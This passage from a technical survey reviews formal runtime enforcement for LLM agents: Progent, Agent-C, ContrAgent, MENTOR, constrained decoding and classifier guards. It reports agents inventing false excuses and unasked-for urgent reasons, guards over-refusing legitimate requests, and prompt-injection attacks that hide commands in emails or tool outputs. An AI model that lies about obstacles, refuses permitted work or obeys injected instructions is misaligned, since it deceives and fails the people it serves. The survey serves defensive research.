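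Wang and colleagues report that hand-written rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run. Other rules prevented every hazardous action in tests of an agent controlling a household robot, and the share of harmless tasks it completed fell only from 59% to 54%. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds, while an agent's whole run took about 10 to 25 seconds. But the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the rule language can express these risks, not that its users would anticipate them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, its rules caught 87% of the risky code, and one rule for the robot banned pouring altogether, even to water a plant.

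Progent is a defence against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, and one email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model that follows this instruction will call the email tool with the stranger's address, and the user may never notice because the summary still arrives.

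A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls according to the tool's name and arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent also blocks any call that no rule covers. In the example, no rule allows sending email, so the attack fails, and Progent returns an error message instructing the agent to continue with its task.

A language model writes the policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. For example, once the agent finds out that the user's Slack name is "alice", the new policy can restrict messages to that name. An SMT solver then checks whether the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed. If so, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, so a hidden instruction cannot silently give the agent more permissions.

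On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The test automatically approved every request for more permissions, as a careless user might, so the result reflects how well the language model wrote the policies and doesn't measure how much the approval step helps. The initial policies alone reduced the rate to 2.5%.

Neither AgentSpec nor Progent has operators for the order of calls, so neither language can directly express a rule such as "identify the customer before opening an order". However, a programmer can write an AgentSpec condition that searches the history, and Progent can replace its policy after each step.

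### Agent-C: rules about order

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system built around such rules. Its two most important forms are:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(*P*, φ, *Q*, ψ) | Whenever the agent calls *P* and φ holds, it has already made a call to *Q* for which ψ holds |
| After(*P*, φ, *Q*, ψ) | Whenever the agent calls *P* and φ holds, it later makes a call to *Q* for which ψ holds |

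In first-order logic, the "before" rule is

∀*t* [ (*P* at *t* ∧ φ) → ∃*t*′ < *t* (*Q* at *t*′ ∧ ψ) ]

and the "after" rule has *t*′ > *t* instead. The conditions φ and ψ can compare the arguments of the two calls. For example, an "after" rule can require an agent that opens a file to close the same file later.

Conditions can also refer to the tool state, the data stored behind the tools. For an online shop, one rule lets the agent open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. The conversation may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C checks by running a small function that the tool's developer supplies. Such functions can read the stored data but not change it.

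When the model proposes a call *c*, Agent-C adds it to the record τ of earlier calls and results and passes this formula to an SMT solver:

(the run begins with τ followed by *c*) ∧ (the run ends at some point) ∧ (the run obeys every rule)

The formula leaves the rest of the run open, so the solver can fill it in with any continuation. If the formula has a solution, at least one continuation obeys the rules, and the runtime executes the call. Otherwise, Agent-C rejects the call.

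If the agent's first call opens an order, the formula has no solution, because the rule requires an earlier customer lookup. If the agent opens a file, the formula has a solution, because the solver can add a later call that closes it. If the agent then tries to end the session with the file still open, Agent-C adds an end marker to the record and runs the solver again. No call can follow the marker, so the formula has no solution and the session ends with an error status.

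After rejecting a call, Agent-C makes the model generate another. If the developer has access to the model's probabilities for each token, Agent-C can backtrack. When an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes only that argument and the model writes it again. When the complete call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes it back to the name of the tool. Companies that offer models only over the internet usually do not reveal these probabilities, so for their models Agent-C has to submit the whole prompt again. Both methods enforce the same rules, but on retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, backtracking cut output tokens per step from about 600 to 359 and raised the share of completed tasks from 36.5% to 42.1%.

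If the model still fails to produce a permitted call within the allotted number of attempts, Agent-C inserts a call to a special tool that only records an error message. The message becomes part of the text the model reads next, so the model can try another approach.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer tries to get something the rules forbid, such as a refund to a different payment method. Across all these tasks, Agent-C raised conformance, the share of runs in which the agent followed every rule, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The results for the ordinary tasks alone were:

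| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Blocking calls led to more completed tasks partly because a task counted as completed only if the agent also followed every rule, so an unrestricted agent got no credit for reaching the goal by breaking one. A rejected call can also prompt the model to carry out the step it skipped. The gain was sometimes small. Claude broke a rule in 30% of the ordinary airline tasks, but preventing this raised the share of completed tasks by only 1.5 percentage points.

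Agent-C made a larger difference on the adversarial tasks. Without it, Claude followed every rule in only 4 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks and carried out the harmful request in 5. With Agent-C, neither model carried out any harmful request.

Weaker models gained the most from Agent-C. Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, completed 25.5% of the ordinary retail tasks by itself and 53.3% with Agent-C. When Kamath and colleagues wrote the same policies in AgentSpec, the model followed every rule in 84% of these tasks and completed 37%. On the airline tasks, however, it completed 38.7% with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C. Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 for the unrestricted agent.

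### ContrAgent: contracts and automata

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses automata, as shields do. Its rules are contracts with two parts. The assumption describes what the environment must provide, such as valid information about who may receive a refund. The guarantee describes what the agent must do as long as the assumption holds. If something goes wrong, the contract makes it possible to tell whether the agent or its environment was at fault.

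Both parts are formulas in LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences. LTLf suits agents because their sessions end. If a rule requires an agent to eventually send a confirmation, the agent violates it by ending the session without sending one.

The basic facts in these formulas are predicates that a program can evaluate without a language model. Some concern the call itself, such as whether the agent is calling a certain tool or whether an argument matches a pattern. Others compare a number with a limit, such as the amount of a refund or the number of calls so far. ContrAgent stores running totals in counters outside the automaton. The automaton receives only the result of each comparison, so it remains finite.

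In one of the examples, the guarantee is

(¬refund U approve) ∧ G (refund → amount ≤ 42)

The agent must obtain an approval, may not issue a refund before then, and may never refund more than 42 dollars at once. The automaton needs a state for "not yet approved", one for "approved" and one for "violated". An approval moves it from the first state to the second. Suppose the agent then proposes a refund of 50 dollars. The predicate "refund" is true and "amount ≤ 42" is false, so this call would move the automaton to "violated" permanently. ContrAgent blocks the refund, removes it from the record and sends the model a message naming the contract it would have broken. The model can then propose a smaller amount.

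This contract allows two refunds of 40 dollars each because it limits the size of each refund but not their total. The designer could prevent this by limiting the agent to one refund per session.

At each call, ContrAgent evaluates the predicates and advances two automata per contract, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee. It keeps a formula for what the rest of the session must still satisfy and simplifies it after every call, instead of building the automata in full. This took a fraction of a millisecond per call on a laptop.

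When an assumption is broken, ContrAgent reports it and can withhold the tool's result from the model, although this does not undo anything the tool has already done. An ordinary shield, by contrast, stops protecting the system once the environment no longer matches the abstraction.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service, including banking and healthcare. Some tasks ask for something the written procedure permits, and others for something it forbids. The agent used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each area:

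| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the rules in the instructions made the agent refuse too many legitimate requests, especially under long procedures. With ten or more rules, it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. On a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, whereas ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is expected, since ContrAgent's verdict depends on the calls and not on the model that makes them. But SOPBench suits the method unusually well, because it supplies each procedure as structured conditions that a program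 can compile into contracts, while most workplaces only have a manual in ordinary prose.

The researchers replayed recorded AgentDojo attacks on 22 language models. Their contracts block a call that changes something, such as a payment, if its target first appeared in a tool's output and is not among the legitimate targets for the task. The contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of useful tasks. Contracts learned from the attacks lowered the rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested them on the same attacks, so this result does not show how they would handle new ones.

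Even the 5.3% depends on favourable conditions, because the researchers took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real system would not have. A replay also cannot show what an agent would have done after a blocked call, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Progent's 1.0%, which came from live runs.

Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its reply. The remaining 18% led to a harmful call, but every argument in it was a legitimate value, so the contracts had no suspicious target to detect. Shi and colleagues describe a similar limit for Progent, which cannot stop an attacker from steering an agent towards one of several products that the user's task allows it to choose.

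The authors may have a commercial interest in these results. Liu works for Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent, and Xiao has posts at Sponsio Labs and the University of California, Berkeley.

### What 100% conformance means

Agent-C's 100% score means that the agent's calls obeyed the formal rules. This result follows almost directly from the design, because Agent-C executes a call only after the solver has found a way to continue within the rules, so the score mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The agent's safety also depends on whether the rules are correct and complete and whether the checker receives correct information.

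Translating a policy into logic can lose part of its meaning. The shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues express this as

same payment method as before ∨ the payment method's name contains "gift_card"

This formula does not ensure that the gift card exists or belongs to the customer, so another check must, such as one inside the refund tool.

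The facts can also be wrong. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tool state during a run. If two agents handle the same order, both may find that it has not been refunded and issue a refund. Rules that require the customer's consent have a similar problem. In the τ-bench tests, Agent-C recorded consent through an extra tool that the agent itself calls. The rule requires only that this call come first, so an agent that wrongly reports the customer's consent still conforms. A faulty labelling function creates the same weakness in an ordinary shield.

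Rules can also be missing. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect by running their contracts on 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs in which agents had done something forbidden. The contracts detected about 75% of these runs. Correcting any errors in the most influential predicate would have raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the undetected violations to missing rules.

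Conversely, breaking a rule is not always harmful. The policies of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, forbid an agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did this in nearly all the runs in which it reached the right outcome, so there was no retail task that it completed without a violation in all four attempts. When Xiao and colleagues excluded this rule from the scoring, the share of such tasks rose to 59%. A conformance score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules the agent broke.

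### Dead ends

Even with correct rules and accurate information, a checker can lead an agent into a dead end, where every possible next step breaks a rule. Suppose an airline has three rules:

- After cancelling a booking, the agent must refund it.
- Before refunding a booking, the agent must have checked the customer's card successfully.
- The agent may check each card only once.

The agent proposes to cancel a booking before checking the card. Agent-C's solver finds a continuation that obeys the rules, in which the agent checks the card, the check succeeds, and the agent issues the refund. Agent-C therefore allows the cancellation, but then the check fails. A refund would now break the second rule, checking again would break the third, and ending the session would break the first.

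This happens because the solver chooses the tools' results as well as the agent's calls. It only has to find one future that obeys the rules, and that can be a future in which every check succeeds. In a safety game, the environment chooses the results, so a shield would block the cancellation until the agent had checked the card. If the check failed, the booking would remain in place.

ContrAgent can run into dead ends even without an unlucky result, because it checks each contract separately. Suppose one contract requires an email to the customer immediately after every refund, and another allows at most five emails per session:

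G (refund → X email)

G (number of emails ≤ 5)

After five refunds and five emails, the agent proposes a sixth refund. This call breaks neither contract, so ContrAgent allows it. The first contract now requires an email as the next call, but the second forbids it. Xiao and colleagues test their contracts for conflicts in advance by checking whether all can hold in the same session. These two contracts pass that test because a session with five refunds satisfies both. Detecting the problem would require working out which refunds lead to a dead end. Even with a single contract, ContrAgent may be late to detect that a violation has become unavoidable, because a formula that nothing can satisfy does not always simplify to "false" immediately.

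How an agent responds to a blocked call depends partly on the language model. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may keep attempting blocked calls if the checker does not point it to a permitted next step, and at a dead end no such step exists. An agent that talks to customers may also invent an excuse. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studied this with GPT-4o in the role of a bank employee. A finite-state machine prevented the agent from opening the billing records that a simulated customer demanded. The researchers then gradually removed the honest ways to refuse, such as admitting to being an AI or citing bank policy.

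The agent invented no technical faults in 360 turns when it had truthful ways to stop, but it did so in 6 of 8 long conversations when most or all of them were unavailable. Once, it blamed a slow "hand-off" between two computer systems that its instructions never mentioned. The experiment doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use, because it was small, used only one, now older, model, and included examples of made-up explanations in the instructions at the highest pressure level. It does suggest that a developer should always leave an agent a truthful way to stop, such as reporting which rule blocked it or transferring the customer to a person.

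However, as with the interrupted bank transfer, such an exit comes too late for the airline customer, who has already lost the booking and still has no refund.

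## Can a shield plan ahead for a language model, and who writes its rules?

MENTOR, the system that Anand and colleagues built, adds the planning that Agent-C and ContrAgent lack. Before any task begins, a program sets up a game between the agent and its tools, then works out which calls are unsafe at each point and which bring the task closer to completion, so when MENTOR blocks a call, it can suggest another. Its rules come from an ordinary written manual, which language models translate into logic. No program can prove that this translation is right, even though a program can solve the game exactly.

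### From a manual to formal rules

The running example is a company manual for business trips, with three rules:

- Check the distance before any booking.
- Do not fly if the distance is below 500 km.
- Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. For this route, the rules about order and the task itself become three LTL formulas:

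¬(book train ∨ book flight) W check distance

G (distance below 500 km → G ¬book flight)

F (train booking confirmed ∨ flight booking confirmed)

The operator W, "weak until", works like "until" except that the second event does not have to happen. The first formula therefore forbids booking before the distance check but does not require a check. The third formula is an obligation, and without it an agent could obey the manual by checking the distance and then stopping.

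MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. The same approach would suit the rule "never delete a file before backing it up".

The rule about business class concerns the value of an argument, so MENTOR gives it to an SMT solver:

class = business → business allowed

Here "business allowed" is a yes-or-no fact that a program computes from the session so far. If a call breaks such a constraint, the solver can also look for a value that satisfies it, such as "economy".

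### The game and its template

A program turns the LTL formulas into a finite game, much as in the water tank example. The agent picks a tool, the environment picks the result, and each position records what the rest of the session must satisfy. A call that breaks a rule leads to a losing position. The call "done", which ends the session, leads to the winning position only if the agent has met all its obligations.

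From this game, another algorithm computes a strategy template, which marks calls at each of the agent's positions. An unsafe call breaks a rule at once or makes a later violation unavoidable. A progressing call helps to meet an open obligation. The agent may choose any safe call, including one that makes no progress. At the start of the travel task, both kinds of booking and "done" are unsafe, and checking the distance is progressing. The session then runs as follows:

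| Step | Call the agent proposes | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | book a train | blocks it and suggests checking the distance |
| 2 | book a flight | blocks it for the same reason |
| 3 | check the distance | allows it, and the tool reports 700 km |
| 4 | book a business-class flight | blocks it and suggests economy class |
| 5 | book an economy flight | allows it, and the tool confirms the booking |

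The template alone would have allowed step 4, because booking a flight counts as progress once the agent knows the distance. The solver blocks that call because of its argument. After step 5, "done" becomes a progressing call.

Whether this kind of planning prevents dead ends depends on how the game models the tools' results. Anand and colleagues describe a call as safe if some compliant way to finish still exists after it. Taken literally, this is the test Agent-C uses, and it can lead to the dead end with the cancelled booking and the failed card check. If the environment could choose every result, the shield would block that cancellation, but it would also treat the trip to Chicago as hopeless, since the airline might reject every booking. Treating results as random solves both problems. An agent that can keep retrying a booking with some fixed chance of success will eventually succeed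 with probability 1, whereas a card check allowed only once may fail for good.

### Templates for goals without a deadline

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses strategy templates to build shields for reinforcement learning, in both a worst-case and a random version. The shields are meant to enforce liveness properties. They make the required action gradually more likely instead of setting a deadline for it.

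The templates in this work contain three kinds of constraint. The agent must never take some actions, and it must eventually stop taking others. There are also groups of actions from which the agent must keep choosing, as long as it keeps returning to states where they are available. If the agent's policy gives action *a* the probability π(*a*), the shield replaces it with a weight:

| Constraint on the action | New weight | What *n* counts |
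|---|---|---|
| never take it | 0 | – |
| eventually stop taking it | π(*a*) − γ*n* | how often the agent has taken it |
| keep choosing from its group | π(*a*) + γ*n* | visits since the agent last chose from the group |

The number γ sets how strongly the shield intervenes. The shield sets negative weights to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then removes every action whose share is at most a small threshold θ and rescales the remaining shares.

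Suppose an agent must keep choosing *a* from time to time but gives it a probability of 0.01, and gives *b* 0.99. With γ = 0.1, ten visits without *a* raise the weight of *a* to 1.01, so the agent chooses it about half the time. If the agent still avoided *a*, the shield with θ = 0.05 would remove *b* after 188 visits, and the agent would have to choose *a*.

*Follow the STARs* proves that a shielded agent that starts in the winning region meets its specification, either in every run or with probability 1, depending on the version. It also proves that, for any chosen number of steps, a small enough γ and θ keep every sequence of that length that could still lead to success almost as likely as without the shield. However, a shield that interferes less may take longer to bring about the required action. The method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

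### Advice as text or as changed probabilities

MENTOR can deliver its decisions to a language model in two ways. One is the prompt shield, which adds text to the tool's output. In step 1, this text names the blocked booking, quotes the rule from the manual and suggests a distance check with both cities filled in. After a permitted call, the text reminds the agent of any open obligations. The shield also rejects "done" while an obligation remains open, although in one set of tests it let the agent stop after 25 calls even if the task was unfinished.

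The token shield also changes the probabilities from which the model picks each token of a tool call, so it needs access to those probabilities. It gives a probability of zero to tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names. It adds η*b* to tokens that continue a progressing call. Here η is a fixed strength, and *b* starts at 1 and grows by 1 for each step on which the agent does not make the call.

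Suppose each tool name is a single token and the agent already knows the distance to Chicago. The model gives another distance check a probability of 0.7, booking a flight 0.2 and "done" 0.1. With η = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the shield removes "done" and raises the flight's weight from 0.2 to 0.7, so the two remaining calls are equally likely. If the agent checks the distance again, the flight's weight rises to 1.2 and its probability to about 63%.

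The token shield handles each argument separately, so the model can still produce a forbidden combination of permitted values. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again before the runtime executes it.

### How well it works

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and reported Pass^5, the probability that all five runs succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on every task has a Pass^5 of only 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The operations and retail tasks below come from MANTRA, a benchmark by members of the same research group, and the bank and healthcare tasks come from AgentOrca, also known as SOPBench.

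| Model | Tasks | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | operations | 62% | 77% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | operations | 64% | 72% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | retail | 21% | 40% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% | – |
| Llama 3.1 | bank | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 | healthcare | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 | bank | 82% | 90% | 84% |

Each of MANTRA's four areas has only 39 to 57 tasks, so chance could explain some of the smaller gains. But the prompt shield raised Pass^5 in all four areas for both GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

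Llama 3.1, a small open model, did not always follow written advice. In one MANTRA task, it had to treat a patient with low magnesium, and the manual required it to check the food inventory first. The prompt shield blocked the model's attempt to hand over milk and suggested the inventory check, but the model tried other calls, repeated the blocked one and never treated the patient. Under the token shield, it checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

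Guards that only block calls often left agents stuck. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, blocked 50 calls in a row in one flight-booking task, including harmless lookups, because it misapplied a rule about asking for confirmation. But MENTOR was not always better. With Qwen3.6 on the operations tasks, 84% of individual runs succeeded under AgentSpec and at most 79% under MENTOR. MENTOR's translation process produced the AgentSpec rules in this comparison.

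The shield made agents more consistent, but it may also have made some tasks impossible to solve. For GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five runs fell slightly in five of eight comparisons, with the largest drop from 95% to 86%. A wrong rule or label might explain this by blocking a task however often the agent tries, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

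These figures are not comparable with Agent-C's 100% conformance. An agent that refused every request could also score 100% on conformance, but its Pass^5 would be zero on tasks that require action. The tasks also differ, because MENTOR controls only tool calls and is not designed for conversations with customers.

### People misread temporal logic

A shield enforces the formula it is given, even if that formula doesn't express what its author meant. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand LTL. They surveyed two groups of students who had taken a course on applied logic and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, most of whom worked on formal methods. When translating English into LTL, both groups of students got 47% of their answers wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Error rates were lower for translating LTL into English,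 at 23% and 24% for the two student groups and 15% for the researchers.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the water tank, that would mean writing "level < 100" instead of G (level < 100). That formula restricts only the first moment, so a shield built from it would let the tank overflow later. When reading formulas, many people also forgot that "until" requires its second event to happen, which is the difference between U and W in the travel rules.

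MENTOR uses LTLf, the finite version of the logic, which has its own pitfalls. For example, no finite session can satisfy G (X red), because the last step has no next step. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave a short survey to attendees of a symposium on such logics, and possibly to some of the attendees' colleagues. About a third of the formulas the respondents wrote (32 of 95) were wrong.

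### Language models as translators

Language models make similar mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents and judged the resulting formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better, but some of the errors were hard to spot.

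One requirement permitted a manual override except under two conditions, *e* and *h*. A typical wrong answer was

G ((*a* ∧ ¬*e* ∧ ¬*h*) → X *p*)

where *a* means that automatic mode is active and *p* that the override is permitted. The formula says when the system must permit the override but never when it must forbid it. If *e* holds, the left side is false and the whole implication is true, whatever happens to *p*. A shield with this rule would allow the override in exactly the cases that the requirement excludes.

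Under another requirement, only the person who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. The models often translated only half of this requirement.

MENTOR's results also depend on which model translates the manual into rules. With Qwen3 as the agent on the operations tasks, the probability of three successful runs in a row was 64% with rules written by Claude Opus 5, 68% with GPT-5.5's rules and 34% with Claude Sonnet's. On the retail tasks, however, Claude Sonnet's rules gave slightly better results than Claude Opus 5's, so a stronger model does not always write better rules.

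A model can formalise more of a manual than people have time to. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar, a language for access rules. Other researchers had written checks for 23 of these rules by hand. The Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs recorded under the handwritten checks.

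This shows that the translated rules are broader, but not that they are correct. The rules stopped 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The agents may have broken the policy that often, since many of the blocks came from a rule that requires confirmation before every change. But rules that were too strict would produce the same figure, and the researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. Cedar also evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones, so Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of requests to future work.

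### Finding mistakes in the rules

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines two ways a formula can be wrong. An unsound formula allows behaviour the user did not intend, so a shield built from it lets harmful actions through. An incomplete formula excludes behaviour the user did intend, so the shield blocks useful work. No program can check directly for either fault, because only the user knows the intended meaning, so the available checks rely on indirect signs of a mistake.

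Some checks examine only the rules. In Mondl and colleagues' system, a program looks for syntax errors, references to nonexistent tools, rules that contradict each other and rules that have no effect. Such checks are reliable but limited. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) points out that a rule naming the wrong resource passes them if that resource exists.

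Testing formal rules on sample sessions can reveal errors in their meaning. In MENTOR, one language model translates the manual into formal rules, while another generates sample sessions and labels each one as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares these labels with the results of applying the rules. If they differ, the translator revises its rules or flags the label as wrong, and a third model resolves any remaining mismatch by checking the manual.

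Agreement on test traces can still be misleading. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) produced ten translations of an airline's policy and revised each until it agreed with a language model's judgement of every decision in a set of recorded sessions. In new sessions, the agent's success rate ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the translation.

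Most failures in the main experiment came from two conditions that the translations had added to cancellations. The more serious one required a covered reason, such as illness, for every cancellation, while the original policy required one only when the customer's right to cancel depended on travel insurance. The recorded sessions could not expose this mistake because they contained only three cancellation attempts, and the judge had labelled all three as violations. A rule that blocked too many cancellations therefore still agreed with every label. Palumbo and colleagues also warn that the translator and the judge used the same model, so a misreading they shared would not cause a disagreement.

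Translating the rules back into plain language is another way to find errors. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) used a model to translate legal rules into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. An SMT solver checked whether the two formulas for each rule were equivalent. Among 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, those that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed, according to a separate language model that compared the original English with the back-translation.

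A wrong formula can survive this round trip. An accurate English description of the override formula would cover only when the system must permit an override. Translating that description into a formula again could give the same result, so the solver would find no difference even though the first translation had dropped the prohibition. Comparing the description with the original requirement could reveal the omission. Palumbo and colleagues make this comparison, and they hide the original from the model that writes the description so that it can't fill in what the rule was supposed to mean. They also link every rule to a numbered requirement, which exposes requirements that have no rule.

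### The model that labels what happens

MENTOR also relies on a language model, the labeller, while the agent works. Before the first call, the labeller turns the employee's request into structured data (Toronto, Chicago, business class, not urgent). When a tool returns ordinary prose, the labeller assigns it one of a few labels defined in the specification, such as "500 km or more". It serves as the labelling function of an ordinary shield, and its mistakes have the same effect as sensor errors. If it misread 300 km as 700 km, the shield would let the agent book a forbidden flight, even if the rules were correct.

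Taking the facts from the request makes it harder for the agent to cheat. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason to get a business-class seat. MENTOR accepts an urgent reason only if the employee gave one, whereas Agent-C's tests relied on the agent to report a customer's consent. But the labeller still reads text from outside sources, so a misleading sentence in a tool's output could lead to a wrong label. Because the list of labels is fixed, such an attack can introduce false facts but can't add new rules.

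The choice of labeller matters more on some tasks than on others. In one area of MANTRA, with Qwen3 as the agent, the probability of three successes in a row was 80% with labels from GPT-4.1, 70% with labels from GPT-4.1 mini, and between 2% and 7% with labels from several open models that had no special training. With labels from a small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels from other tasks, it was 68%. On the retail tasks, all the labellers led to similar results.

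Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their translation process does not guarantee correct rules. They argue that no perfect method exists, that human experts also find the task difficult, and that the process should become more reliable as language models improve. The surveys by Greenman and colleagues support the point about experts. A company also has to translate each manual only once, so it is practical to have a person review every rule before the shield is used. The labeller's decisions are harder to review, because it makes new ones during every task.

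## What can be enforced when the action is free text or code?

Agent-C, ContrAgent and MENTOR check tool calls, where a program can read the tool's name and each argument. A reply to a customer has no such fields, and most of the attacks that got past ContrAgent involved no malicious tool call. Some tools also accept a whole script as an argument. A program can guarantee the form of free text but not its meaning. It can guarantee more about code, because a programming language fixes what each operation does.

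### Keeping only what can still be completed

Constrained decoding limits which tokens a language model can pick next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a version that uses a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, such as all well-formed files in some data format. At each step, a parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens the grammar allows next, and the software that runs the model drops all the others. MENTOR's token shield uses the same mechanism for tool names.

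Let *L* be the set of valid texts. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, define its prefix language as

*L*ᵖ = {*s* : some continuation *s*′ makes *ss*′ a text in *L*}

After the text *s*, the software keeps a token *t* only if *st* is in *L*ᵖ, and it lets the model stop only if *s* is in *L*. An ordinary grammar checker can't do this because it rejects every unfinished text.

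The prefix language plays the part of a shield's winning region, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The proof that the model never gets stuck is the same too. Any text in *L*ᵖ has a valid continuation, so either it is already complete or the first character of that continuation is a permitted token. (Vocabularies contain all common single characters.)

Text generation is simpler than a safety game in one respect, because the model writes every token and there is no opponent. Agent-C's test, which checks only whether at least one possible continuation obeys the rules, is therefore enough for text, although it can lead to dead ends with tool calls. The guarantee covers only finished texts, and a length limit can stop the model before it finishes.

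### A forbidden word and its paraphrases

Suppose a support agent has seen the password "swordfish" and must never reveal it. A designer can build an automaton whose state is the number of letters from the start of "swordfish" that the text ends with. States 0 to 8 are safe and state 9 is an error. After "The password is swordfi", the automaton is in state 7, so the software masks the tokens "sh" and "shing". It still allows "s", which leads to state 8, where it would mask "h". Every safe state has some permitted next letter, so the model can always go on writing.

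If the password is "swordfish", an automaton that blocks this string guarantees that the agent's text never contains it. But the agent can still write "it's a weapon with a blade, then an animal with fins, as one word", spell the password backwards, or describe it in French. The designer can add each of these to the automaton, but nobody can list every text that reveals the password, partly because that depends on what the reader already knows. The automaton also blocks harmless sentences such as "We serve grilled swordfish on Fridays."

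If the agent needs to say only a few things, the designer can restrict it to a fixed set of reply templates, such as "Your refund of … dollars is on its way." A person can read every template in advance and judge what it means, but the agent can no longer hold a conversation.

### When a classifier takes the place of a predicate

The usual way to handle paraphrases is to use a second model to classify text by its meaning. A shield can use this classifier as a predicate, but the shield's proof then assumes that the classifier is right about every text, which nobody can prove. The best available evidence is an error rate on a set of test cases.

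These error rates vary a lot. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) collected results on a benchmark in which a web agent must refuse activities that the rules forbid to a particular user. LLaMA-Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 13% of the forbidden cases. GuardAgent, which uses GPT-4, caught 80%, and AGrail, which uses GPT-4o, caught 98%. Newer models may do better than these older ones. In Kamath and colleagues' tests of Agent-C with open models, agents followed every rule in 74% of runs when a learned guard, DynaGuard, monitored them, compared with 100% under logical checks.

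Even 98% is far from a guarantee. If the classifier misses 2% of harmful texts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 harmful texts gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An attacker can do better than this by trying different wordings until one works. The miss rate was measured on other texts, so it is a poor guide to how often such wordings get through. Xiao and colleagues add that the verdicts of language models acting as judges are hard to reproduce, so the same text may pass one time and fail the next.

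### How masking distorts the output

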